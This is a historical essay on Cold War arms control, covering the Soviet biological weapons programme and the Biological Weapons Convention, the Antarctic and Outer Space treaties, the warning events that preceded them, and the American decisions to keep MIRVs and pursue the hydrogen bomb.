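The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was small and unproductive, and some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless, as American officials thought of theirs. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) explains why Moscow nevertheless made the opposite choice from Nixon's. He and Leitenberg wrote the standard history of the programme in 2012, based partly on interviews with its former scientists.

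Much of the initiative came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious young biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and several former colleagues said he had little personal interest in weapons. According to a later defector, he wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that national defence required new biological weapons made with the latest techniques. He reportedly said that nobody there would pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits the quotation may be apocryphal.

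Ovchinnikov found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since the 1950s and wanted to save it. Together they gave the Soviet programme the kind of backing that the American one had lacked in 1969. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military detail and left such choices to the Ministry of Defence.

Leitenberg writes that the Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. Zilinskas dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971 because the documents are still secret. The expansion became a legal violation when the treaty entered into force in 1975.

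The programme became the largest any country has run. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, divided among the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Seven or eight plants were ready to start mass production if war seemed near, and together they could have made thousands of tons of agents within a year.

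The purpose of the weapons is less clear. The Bangor Daily News describes a plan to spread disease among Americans who had survived a nuclear war, and some of the Soviet scientists believed such a plan existed. Yet Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a long-range missile with a biological warhead. Its bombers could have reached no part of the United States except Alaska, so he concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China. Many of the scientists named China, whose enormous population worried Soviet planners after the border fighting of 1969. In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not settle the question.

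### Did Soviet leaders think Nixon was lying?

One explanation for the programme is that Soviet leaders did not believe the American renunciation. There is good evidence of distrust below the leadership. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had attended briefings at which the KGB, the security service, said the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited the former weapons laboratories that the United States was turning over to cancer research, and afterwards complained that the visit had been superficial.

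American intelligence may have made this worse. Garthoff, the former State Department official who told a Soviet diplomat in 1963 that Washington would not insist on inspection in orbit, asks in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". From 1965 the FBI and the Army used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological work. After November 1969 they also sent messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg says that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and that the government stopped it by the middle of that year.

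The false messages arrived while the Soviet decision was taking shape, so they could have influenced it. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief and led to a great expansion of the work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former officials and scientists. The Central Committee papers he had seen never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so its absence from them is weak evidence about 1971.

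The deception probably did not cause the Soviet programme. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the United States had really disarmed, though they may not have told anyone else. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons, and a secret American programme would have been a useful argument for Smirnov and Ovchinnikov. Officials who heard it could not easily disprove it. Some may have sincerely believed it, while others knew it was false.

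Soviet assumptions also made the story easy to believe. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article about weapons that might harm some ethnic groups more than others. A similar article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have signalled official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same of the American one.

Inspections might have helped here too. The United States let the press watch it destroy its stocks, but no treaty gave Soviet experts the right to visit any American laboratory they suspected. A few more visits would not have changed Ovchinnikov's ambitions, but they would have given sceptics in Moscow evidence to use against his arguments.

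### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city but could not prove this from outside, and the Soviet Union did not let foreigners investigate.

The proof came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger in 1969, went to the city with colleagues and published the results in *Science* in 1994. They traced where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Farm animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on a day shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat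 would have made people ill wherever it was sold, not mainly along this strip, so the team concluded that the germs had escaped into the air from the laboratory.

Sverdlovsk was a warning, but the treaty gave other governments no right to inspect. With that right, they could have sent doctors within weeks, while victims and records were still available. Instead, other countries argued about the cause for over a decade. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history describes Western intelligence on the Soviet programme for most of the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value".

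### Gorbachev's denials and Yeltsin's admission

The secret came out after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. In the spring of 1990, the two governments formally asked Moscow to end it. Leitenberg writes that between May 1990 and July 1991 they raised it with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times.

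Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, but Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Soviet leaders had discussed it since 1986, when officials proposed destroying the stockpiles but keeping the rest of the programme. The History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that documents released by the National Security Archive in 2010 record the leaders' debate over the cover-up. Leitenberg partly excuses Gorbachev because he was losing control of the country and his generals routinely lied to him.

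Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 under American pressure that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. He promised to close the programme and dismiss the officers in charge of it, but left them in their jobs. That September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its military biological sites to visitors. Talks on how to do this continued until 1996 and ended without result.

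Western aid helped convert the programme's civilian laboratories, and foreign visitors could confirm that they had turned to peaceful work. But three Ministry of Defence laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again claimed that all Soviet work had been defensive. Zilinskas warns that the closed laboratories could support a new weapons programme. It is not known whether they already do, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas acknowledged in their book that the situation might be better than people fear.

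### Did the treaty fail?

The treaty failed to disarm the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme and ran it in violation of the treaty from 1975 until the country collapsed in 1991. Soviet scientists gained knowledge that cannot now be erased. The accident at Sverdlovsk killed more people than any known accident in the American programme. The ban may even have made cheating more attractive, because an enemy that trusted the treaty would have been less prepared for a surprise attack, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners valued surprise.

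These harms have to be compared with what would have happened without a treaty. The United States would still have disarmed, since Nixon had decided to do so before the negotiations had properly begun. The Soviet Union would very likely still have built its weapons, since the scientists and officers who wanted them had their own reasons. The treaty's main harm to the United States was false confidence, but few American officials put much trust in Soviet promises to begin with.

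The ban did constrain the Soviet Union in some ways. Because the programme was illegal, Moscow had to hide it more carefully than its nuclear weapons, and it could not use a secret weapon to deter anyone. The convention also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for their complaints in 1990, because without it the programme Pasechnik revealed would have broken no rule against having such weapons.

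Elsewhere the treaty has done better. It had 183 parties by the beginning of 2021. Iraq did build biological weapons, and the UN sent inspectors after the Gulf War of 1991 to have them destroyed. But biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people expected, and Richard Guthrie, who has reported on meetings about the convention for two decades, gives the treaty much of the credit in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). It is hard to say how much it deserves, since states may also have avoided the weapons because they seem less useful to an army in practice than in theory. Still, no government today openly claims a right to have them. Even Russia, when it defends the Soviet record, denies that there was an offensive programme and does not try to justify one.

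### The protocol of 2001

The parties tried several times to add the missing verification. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and defensive research, but this commitment was political, not legally binding. In 1991, as the Soviet programme was coming to light, they asked a group of experts to study ways to verify compliance. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995.

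By 2001 the chairman had a full draft. It would have had states declare their most relevant sites and receive visits from an international organisation. In July the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft and refused to negotiate further on that basis. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defensive research and drug companies' trade secrets.

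The first of these objections was serious, because a few visits to declared laboratories would probably not have uncovered Biopreparat, which had real civilian work to show visitors. But visits can make cheating harder, since a government has to prepare a cover story for every site and make sure every employee sticks to it. The Americans compared the protocol with reliable verification, which nobody knew how to provide, although the actual alternative was no verification at all. Several other governments, including some that later called for the talks to resume, had also contributed to the failure by weakening the draft in the 1990s.

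The United States had demanded inspection in the 1950s, but by 2001 it had a large biotechnology industry and a growing biodefence programme to protect from foreign inspectors.

### Trump's proposal and the talks of 2026

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention. He promised an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", but did not explain how it would work.

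AI could plausibly help with part of checking compliance by comparing what governments declare with satellite images, scientific publications and equipment orders, then picking out sites that deserve a closer look. It would still need data from governments that may not want to supply them. Someone would then have to enter the sites and judge whether the work inside was peaceful, a question Article I has always left open. Rival governments would also have to trust whoever built and ran the system.

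The negotiators in Geneva have been working on something more modest. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision. When it met from 17 to 21 August 2026, its chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, warned that scientists were using AI to design viruses unknown in nature. Guthrie's daily reports on the session mention no discussion of Trump's verification system, but they record that the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. At earlier sessions, Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction of the talks.

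By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or in informal talks. But governments can withdraw from every agreed passage if the whole report fails, and the remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes, such as the one over trade restrictions. The group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a conference of all the parties in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, said in August that he was optimistic, but that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

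Agreement on the draft in December would create one body to review new science and another to promote cooperation, but it would not put inspectors into laboratories. Verification would go to a further working group, where governments would still have to decide whether any arrangement could be binding.

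## Had the dangers really not been experienced?

The governments that agreed to these treaties already had some experience of the dangers. By 1959 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had poisoned a Japanese fishing crew. By 1967 a nuclear explosion in space had disabled satellites, and the superpowers had come close to war over Cuba. Long before 1972, Japan had spread plague and cholera among Chinese civilians.

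These events bear on three claims about what restraint requires. The boldest is that foresight alone can lead governments to give up a weapon, before anyone has experienced the danger. A more cautious claim is that governments need a warning event, in which something goes visibly wrong on a smaller scale. The third is that they need a real catastrophe, but that it can happen to somebody else.

An event that came before a treaty did not necessarily cause it. To judge whether it did, it helps to ask whether the weapon later banned caused the harm, whether the harm fell on the states that made the decision, and whether those states' records show that it influenced their decision.

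### Antarctica: shots at Hope Bay and fallout from Bikini

On 1 February 1952 the *John Biscoe*, a British survey ship, landed a civilian party at Hope Bay to re-establish a base. Argentines already on shore fired a machine gun over their heads and forced them back on board. Sir Miles Clifford, the governor of the Falkland Islands, telegraphed London that this "presumably constitutes an act of war", according to History Today's *A Cold War*. Argentina's foreign ministry immediately explained that its commander had acted in error. Clifford went to Hope Bay in a frigate, and the British re-established the base without further trouble, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 20 February 1952 vol 496 c21W* (1952). Argentina's formal reply still claimed the territory, as Hansard's *HC Deb 03 March 1952 vol 497 cc3-4W* (1952) shows.

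The quarrel was about land, and it helps to explain why Britain and Argentina, which both negotiated the Antarctic Treaty, might have wanted to freeze territorial claims and keep armed garrisons off the continent. It has little to do with nuclear weapons, and Musto does not mention it in *Cold Calculations*.

Fallout had more influence on the nuclear ban. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. Its planners expected an explosion of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15. The bomb exploded on a coral reef and threw up enormous amounts of radioactive debris, much of which fell on inhabited islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the United States evacuated 236 islanders and 28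 of its own servicemen, while its *Castle BRAVO at 70* gives a total of just over 230, Americans included. The people of Rongelap, 110 miles from the explosion, waited two days for evacuation.

The world learned of the accident from a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, or *Lucky Dragon*. It had been working 14 miles outside the danger area the US Navy had marked, and its crew of 23 had no warning of the test. They returned to port on 14 March with radiation sickness. Later research put their exposure at 290 roentgens, while the Atomic Energy Commission's limit for its own staff was 3.9. One crewman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have made worse.

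The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within two months of the explosion. They argued that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up and then break it, and that any political benefit to the United States would not last. The accident had more effect on public opinion, and through it on Eisenhower. By 1959 American tests had stopped while talks went on in Geneva. Eisenhower did not want the country "crucified on a cross of atoms" by the rest of the world, and Project Plowshare put off its peaceful explosions in 1959 and 1960.

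India's own case about Antarctica concerned future harm. In the Wilson Center's *Telegram, from Foreign Secretary to Indian Embassies, 'The Question of Antarctica'* (1956), sent exactly two years after Castle Bravo, the foreign secretary wrote that explosions there "may have very harmful results on the climate of the whole world". He mentioned no past test, though Nehru's earlier appeal makes it hard to believe that Bravo had not influenced the foreign secretary.

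Argentine officials, by contrast, pointed to things that had already happened: the Argus tests over the South Atlantic, and fallout from the Pacific and Siberia. Luis Sanz of the foreign ministry said that the public had "developed a phobia" of explosions near home. The physical danger from Argus was probably slight. *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010), a report for the Pentagon, lists each Argus bomb at one or two kilotons, roughly a ten-thousandth of Bravo's yield, exploding about 500 kilometres up. But the tests had taken place in Argentina's part of the world without anyone consulting the Argentines.

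Historians differ over how much the protest movement mattered. Jason Kendall Moore argues in *Particular generalisation* (2008) that it influenced the treaty's test ban, which the United States opposed at first because it hoped to keep the right to test. But the delegations disagreed only about peaceful explosions, never about weapons tests, and Musto gives more weight to Argentine elections and Soviet manoeuvres. On either account, southern governments brought the fear of fallout into the conference.

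Japan was the one country at the conference whose citizens the Bravo test had injured, but it did not lead the demand for a total ban. In the last days it joined Australia, Britain and South Africa in promoting a text that would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions if every party consented.

The evidence therefore suggests different answers for different parts of the treaty. The ban on military bases rested mainly on foresight. Armed Argentines had driven off a British party at Hope Bay, but nobody had built the missile bases Phleger later described, which would have been within range of South America, southern Africa and Australia. The ban on all nuclear explosions owed much to warning events, though these had happened elsewhere and influenced Argentina more than the United States.

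### Space: Starfish Prime and the Cuban missile crisis

On 9 July 1962 the United States launched a 1.4-megaton warhead on a rocket from the ground and exploded it 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, released vast numbers of fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Satellites that passed through the belt took a dose of radiation on every orbit. The scientists had not expected the belt to be so strong or to do so much damage.

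The electrons damaged solar cells and transistors. Transit 4B, an American navigation satellite, lost about a fifth of its solar power in three weeks and stopped transmitting after 24 days. TRAAC, a research satellite, lasted 36 days. Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, was launched the day after the explosion. One of its command decoders began to fail in August, and its controllers lost the satellite permanently in February 1963. Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, lost a quarter of its solar-cell efficiency.

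Porteous writes that the explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Conrad and colleagues also blame it for damage to at least eight, but they list nine, and only four of those were in orbit that night. The other five were launched later into radiation that was already there, some of it possibly from later tests.

The belt also threatened astronauts. On 5 September Kennedy met McNamara and NASA officials to discuss whether further tests would endanger Walter Schirra, who was due to orbit the Earth a few weeks later. The administration postponed the tests until he had landed. An Air Force spokesman said afterwards that the radiation left by Starfish Prime would have killed Schirra if he had flown above 640 kilometres.

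The tests then resumed, and between 20 October and 4 November the United States exploded four more warheads at high altitude and the Soviet Union three, some of them at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. These seven explosions suggest that Starfish Prime had not persuaded either government that nuclear explosions in space were intolerable.

Porteous nevertheless traces the Outer Space Treaty to the recognition that such weapons would do indiscriminate and lasting damage in space. The best argument for this view is that both superpowers were coming to rely on satellites, and Starfish Prime showed that one explosion could ruin satellites on both sides. But the order of events does not fit this view well. Kennedy had set up a committee on space negotiations six weeks before the test. The day after the test, the National Security Council recorded a policy that still required inspection.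 In the months that followed, officials argued mostly about spy satellites and about how little an orbital bomb would add to the missiles on the ground.

The Starfish warhead also never went into orbit, so Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty would not have prohibited the test. Starfish Prime may have contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned such explosions, and the National Security Archive credits Castle Bravo with helping to start the movement that led to the treaty.

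The Cuban missile crisis is more likely to have influenced the ban on orbital weapons. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks nuclear war was a real possibility. The missiles were on land, but the dispute was about a superpower placing nuclear weapons close to its rival, and a bomb in low orbit could have passed over American territory several times a day.

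The crisis cannot explain the American position, because Kennedy approved it on 2 October, two weeks before he knew about the missiles. It may partly explain why, over the following year, the Soviet Union dropped its demand about American foreign bases, although the growing Soviet use of spy satellites is another possible reason. American records cannot show which mattered more.

The United States fairly clearly agreed to ban orbital weapons without having experienced them, though a frightening event of a different kind probably helped persuade the Soviet Union.

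### Biological weapons: Japan's attacks on China

Of the three weapons, only biological weapons had already killed civilians on a large scale in the way their later ban was meant to prevent. In the 1930s the Japanese army set up a biological warfare organisation in occupied Manchuria under the army doctor Shiro Ishii. Its best-known part, Unit 731, infected prisoners with diseases and cut some of them open alive. The usual estimate is that at least 3,000 people died in its experiments.

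The army also used the weapons in the field. In October 1940 a Japanese aircraft dropped grain and plague-infected fleas on the port of Ningbo, causing an outbreak that killed about a hundred people. A similar attack on Changde followed in November 1941. During a campaign in Zhejiang and Jiangxi provinces in 1942, Japanese units contaminated wells and food with cholera, typhoid and other diseases as they withdrew. Some Japanese troops moved into the contaminated areas, and more than 1,700 of them reportedly died.

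Estimates of the Chinese death toll run from thousands to several hundred thousand. Historians often give a figure of about 200,000, and a 2002 symposium in China put the total for attacks and experiments at 580,000. The estimates differ largely because they count different deaths. The people who fell ill soon after a known attack number in the hundreds or thousands, while the high figures include epidemics that lasted months or years and spread far from the original site. Plague and cholera also occurred naturally in China, and war, hunger and the flight of refugees made every outbreak worse, so nobody can say exactly how many people would have died without the attacks. The Japanese army destroyed many of its records in 1945, and Chinese officials could not count the dead reliably during the war.

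Even the lower estimates describe a terrible crime, but it tended to encourage American work on biological weapons rather than restrain it. Reports of the attacks had reached Washington by 1942, when they were one argument for starting an American programme. After the war the United States shielded Ishii and his colleagues from prosecution in return for their data, including the results of experiments on prisoners. The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen at Khabarovsk in December 1949 for their part in the programme, but many people in the West dismissed the trial as propaganda. The American deal with Ishii's group did not become widely known until the early 1980s, long after Nixon's decision.

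China, where the victims lived, had no part in that decision or in negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention, which it joined only in 1984. Japan's attacks also do not appear among the main reasons that officials gave Nixon in the autumn of 1969. The officials used the Army's own trials to judge what the weapons could do, and strategic reasoning to judge whether a president would ever want to use them. The accidents at Dugway and on Okinawa that made the subject urgent involved nerve gas. Nixon's decision therefore combined foresight about biological weapons with warnings from nerve gas accidents, and Japan's biological attacks had little visible influence on it.

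### How much experience did restraint need?

| Event | Did the harm come from what the treaty later banned? | Did it fall on the states that decided? | Did it move them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope Bay, 1952 | Partly: armed men, but no nuclear weapon | Britain, though nobody was hurt | Perhaps on territorial claims, with no sign of influence on the nuclear ban |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Partly: a nuclear explosion, but in the Pacific | Japan, and islanders under American rule | Fear of fallout moved Argentina, which put pressure on the United States |
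| Starfish Prime, 1962 | No: the warhead was never in orbit | The United States and Britain, which lost satellites | It delayed some tests, but there is little sign that it led to the orbital ban |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | No: the missiles were on land | Both superpowers | Probably the Soviet Union; the American decision came earlier |
| Japan's attacks on China, 1940–42 | Yes | No | No sign of it in 1969 |
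| Nerve gas accidents, 1968–69 | No: the gas was a chemical weapon | The United States | They added to the pressure for Nixon's review |

The American decisions on orbital bombs and biological weapons are the strongest examples of foresight. No country had orbited a nuclear weapon or attacked the United States with germs, and officials reached their conclusions largely from calculations and trials. But they foresaw most clearly that the weapons would be of little use to them, and this influenced them more than fear of a disaster. The decisions are therefore weak evidence that foresight alone would make a government give up a weapon it valued.

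Something alarming did precede each agreement, as people who think a warning is necessary can point out. Argentina hardened its position after years of news about fallout, the Soviet Union dropped its conditions after the Cuban missile crisis, and Laird asked for a review after the sheep died at Dugway. But the alarm never came from the weapon that governments gave up. It drew public attention and forced officials to defend policies they had neglected. Warnings also often failed, as when the Joint Chiefs dismissed a test moratorium after Castle Bravo. Warnings seem to have affected when governments acted, and how strict the ban in Antarctica was, more than whether anyone still wanted the weapon.

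Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where American atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in August 1945, are the best evidence that someone else's catastrophe can be enough to prompt restraint. The diplomats who discussed Antarctica and outer space knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. They only had to imagine that the harm might come from a new place. Without that knowledge, Castle Bravo and the Cuban crisis would have been much less frightening. But the United States and the Soviet Union had the same knowledge while building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so it cannot explain why they agreed to keep these weapons out of Antarctica and orbit but not out of silos and submarines.

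## Which weapons did the same governments refuse to give up?

Explaining why governments gave up some weapons requires looking at the ones they kept, because anything that helped bring about restraint should be missing, or at least weaker, in those cases. Officials foresaw some danger before each of the three agreements, but if they also foresaw danger from weapons they went on to build, foresight does not explain the agreements. The same reasoning applies to public protest, advice from scientists and the ability to check a rival from outside.

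The closest comparison is a missile that Nixon insisted on keeping in the autumn of 1969, as he gave up biological weapons. He made both decisions with the same national security adviser, secretary of defense and Joint Chiefs of Staff, while facing the same rival.

### One missile, several targets

MIRV stands for *multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle*. The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. A missile with MIRVs carries several. After its main engines burn out, a small steering stage adjusts course before releasing each warhead, so that each one falls on a separate target.

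In 1958 a Pentagon committee listed multiple warheads among several ways to get past a missile defence, according to *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (1970). York, a physicist and former head of research at the Pentagon, said designers first planned to scatter the warheads like shot from a shotgun, all at one target. Then they worked out how to aim each one separately, which gave planners more choices and made the defender's job harder. York thought the designers also liked the idea because it was complicated enough to show off their skill.

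In 1965 the Johnson administration decided to go ahead with its response to the missile defence the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. By 1970 the Moscow system had about 70 interceptors, and by York's figures the American response would add about 5,000 warheads.

Critics worried most about missiles in silos. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, and an attacker aims two warheads at every silo in case one fails. Firing all 1,000 missiles would destroy at most 500 and leave the attacker with none. If each missile carries three warheads, 667 missiles can cover all 1,000 silos, and the attacker keeps 333 in reserve. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to fire first, if only for fear that the other will. Submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate, but the Soviet Union kept a much larger share of its force in silos than the United States did.

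Defenders of the American programme said its warheads were too small to threaten silos, unlike the five-megaton warheads the Soviet Union was testing for its large SS-9 missile. York replied that accuracy mattered more than explosive power. Tripling a warhead's accuracy increases the danger to a silo about as much as making the warhead 25 times as powerful. The usual public estimate was that American missiles landed within a quarter of a mile of the target. York calculated that if engineers halved that distance, one of the small warheads planned for the Minuteman missile would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying a silo. Accuracy relative to range had improved 400-fold in 25 years, so a cautious Soviet planner would expect engineers to halve the distance soon.

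York also feared that governments would protect their missiles by launching them as soon as radar reported an attack. A president would then have from a few minutes to about twenty minutes to decide, and the alarm might be false. Less than three weeks later, at the arms talks in Vienna, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov argued for a ban on producing multiple warheads. He said that, thanks to early warning, the silos "may be empty" when an enemy tried to strike them. *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), an American government paper, quotes his remarks.

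### The chance to stop the tests

Satellite photographs of a silo don't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. Flight tests are easier to observe, because radar can follow the warheads as they separate. A State Department memo of March 1970, held by the National Security Archive, concluded that nobody could adequately check a ban only on deploying multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) without highly intrusive inspections, and that a ban would have to centre on flight tests. The ban therefore had to come before either side finished testing. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven Minuteman missiles with them and planned 21 more flights within a year.

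Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), a history based on American archives, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the spring of 1969, Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no new missile launchers, no missile defences and no MIRVs. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9, so that 400 of those missiles could aim 3,200 warheads at the American silos. Two members of Kissinger's staff came to favour the proposal. Laird agreed in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest but had changed his mind by September.

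The National Security Council discussed the question that June, according to the *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Nixon called Smith's proposal "a gimmick", but he also asked General Wheeler why the country should not stop testing for a year. Wheeler objected that the American design was not yet satisfactory, while the Soviet one might be. When Nixon asked whether MIRVs mattered because they could hit additional targets, Wheeler said yes. Nixon later said, according to the notes, "First strike, counterforce can be an asset." Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons. The notes are too brief to show exactly what he meant, but he seems to have been attracted to the same ability that alarmed the critics.

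Nixon remembered that the United States had ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis. That lead was disappearing, and MIRVs were a cheap way to regain some of it, because they could double or triple the number of warheads without new silos.

On 24 October 1969, a month before he renounced biological weapons, Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". American and Soviet delegates opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with exploratory meetings in Helsinki that November and December. Nixon did not let his delegation raise MIRVs there, and the Soviets did not raise them either.

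Critics pressed Nixon at least as hard over MIRVs as over biological weapons. Scientists advised against both, the State Department wanted to give up both, and 45 members of Congress had warned about MIRVs and missile defence in June. But Wheeler could explain what MIRVs were for and, by the autumn, had the support of Laird's department, neither of which was true for biological weapons.

### Two proposals made to be refused

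On 9 April 1970, a week before the full negotiations opened in Vienna, the Senate debated a resolution sponsored by two Republicans, John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky and Edward Brooke of Massachusetts. The Congressional Record (1970) shows that it called for a mutual freeze on testing and deploying new strategic nuclear weapons, and that the Democratic leadership also supported it. The resolution passed by 72 votes to 6 but did not bind the president.

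Nixon had asked officials for four possible negotiating positions, and three of them permitted MIRVs, according to *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970). He nevertheless needed to offer a ban to satisfy Congress. The two governments made these proposals that April:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
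| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on site | Required | None |

The American proposal would have let the United States build and store thousands of the warheads it had already tested, while the Soviet Union could not have tested any. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, while the United States had no way to check that Soviet factories were idle. Kieninger writes that Nixon and Kissinger demanded inspectors to make sure that Moscow would refuse. The State Department, Kissinger's own scientific advisers and an outside committee under the lawyer John McCloy all thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. McCloy wrote to Nixon that the offer exposed the government to the criticism that it had been unreasonable.

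The administration later blamed the Soviet Union. Its *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) say the United States had tried to limit testing and deployment, which were easiest to check, and that Soviet negotiators would not accept inspectors. This account is true but incomplete. An American participant in the talks told the broadcaster WGBH that his delegation had asked permission to add a ban on production, without dropping any other demand, and that the White House had refused.

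The same participant said senior Soviet officials had told him their government would have accepted a ban on tests, even though it would have frozen the American lead. Kissinger disagreed, and Moscow had good reason to distrust a ban that left only the United States with a tested weapon. Nobody can settle the question from American records, but the evidence that Nixon did not want a ban is much stronger than the evidence that he could have had one.

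### What the MIRV decision led to

The United States finished its MIRV tests in the summer of 1970 and then deployed the missiles. The five-year agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972 limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads. The Soviet Union could keep more missiles, while the United States had about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700. Kissinger told senators that the American lead would last for the whole five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too.

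Kissinger was already worried by March 1973, when he told the new chief negotiator that equally good Soviet MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again". A few weeks later he offered Nixon three options in the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1973). Nixon chose the one that would bar MIRVs from Soviet land-based missiles but let the United States keep its own. Brezhnev flatly refused. That August, Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

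Soviet tests began that summer and deployment followed in 1974. The Soviet Union then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. In November 1974 the two governments agreed to limit each side to 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs. By then a complete ban was hardly possible, because neither side could tell from outside whether the other had removed the extra warheads. According to Potter (1977), critics and supporters of the American position in the first talks tended to agree that the prospects for a ban were poor.

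### The hydrogen bomb

American scientists had given an even stronger warning twenty years earlier. In the autumn of 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, officials debated an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. All eight members present opposed the effort.

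Six of the eight advisers wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They thought its power would be limited only by the size of the aircraft or ship that carried it, and feared that radioactivity from a few such bombs might affect the whole world. They called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and argued that the existing atomic bombs would be about as effective in retaliation. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought instruments could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

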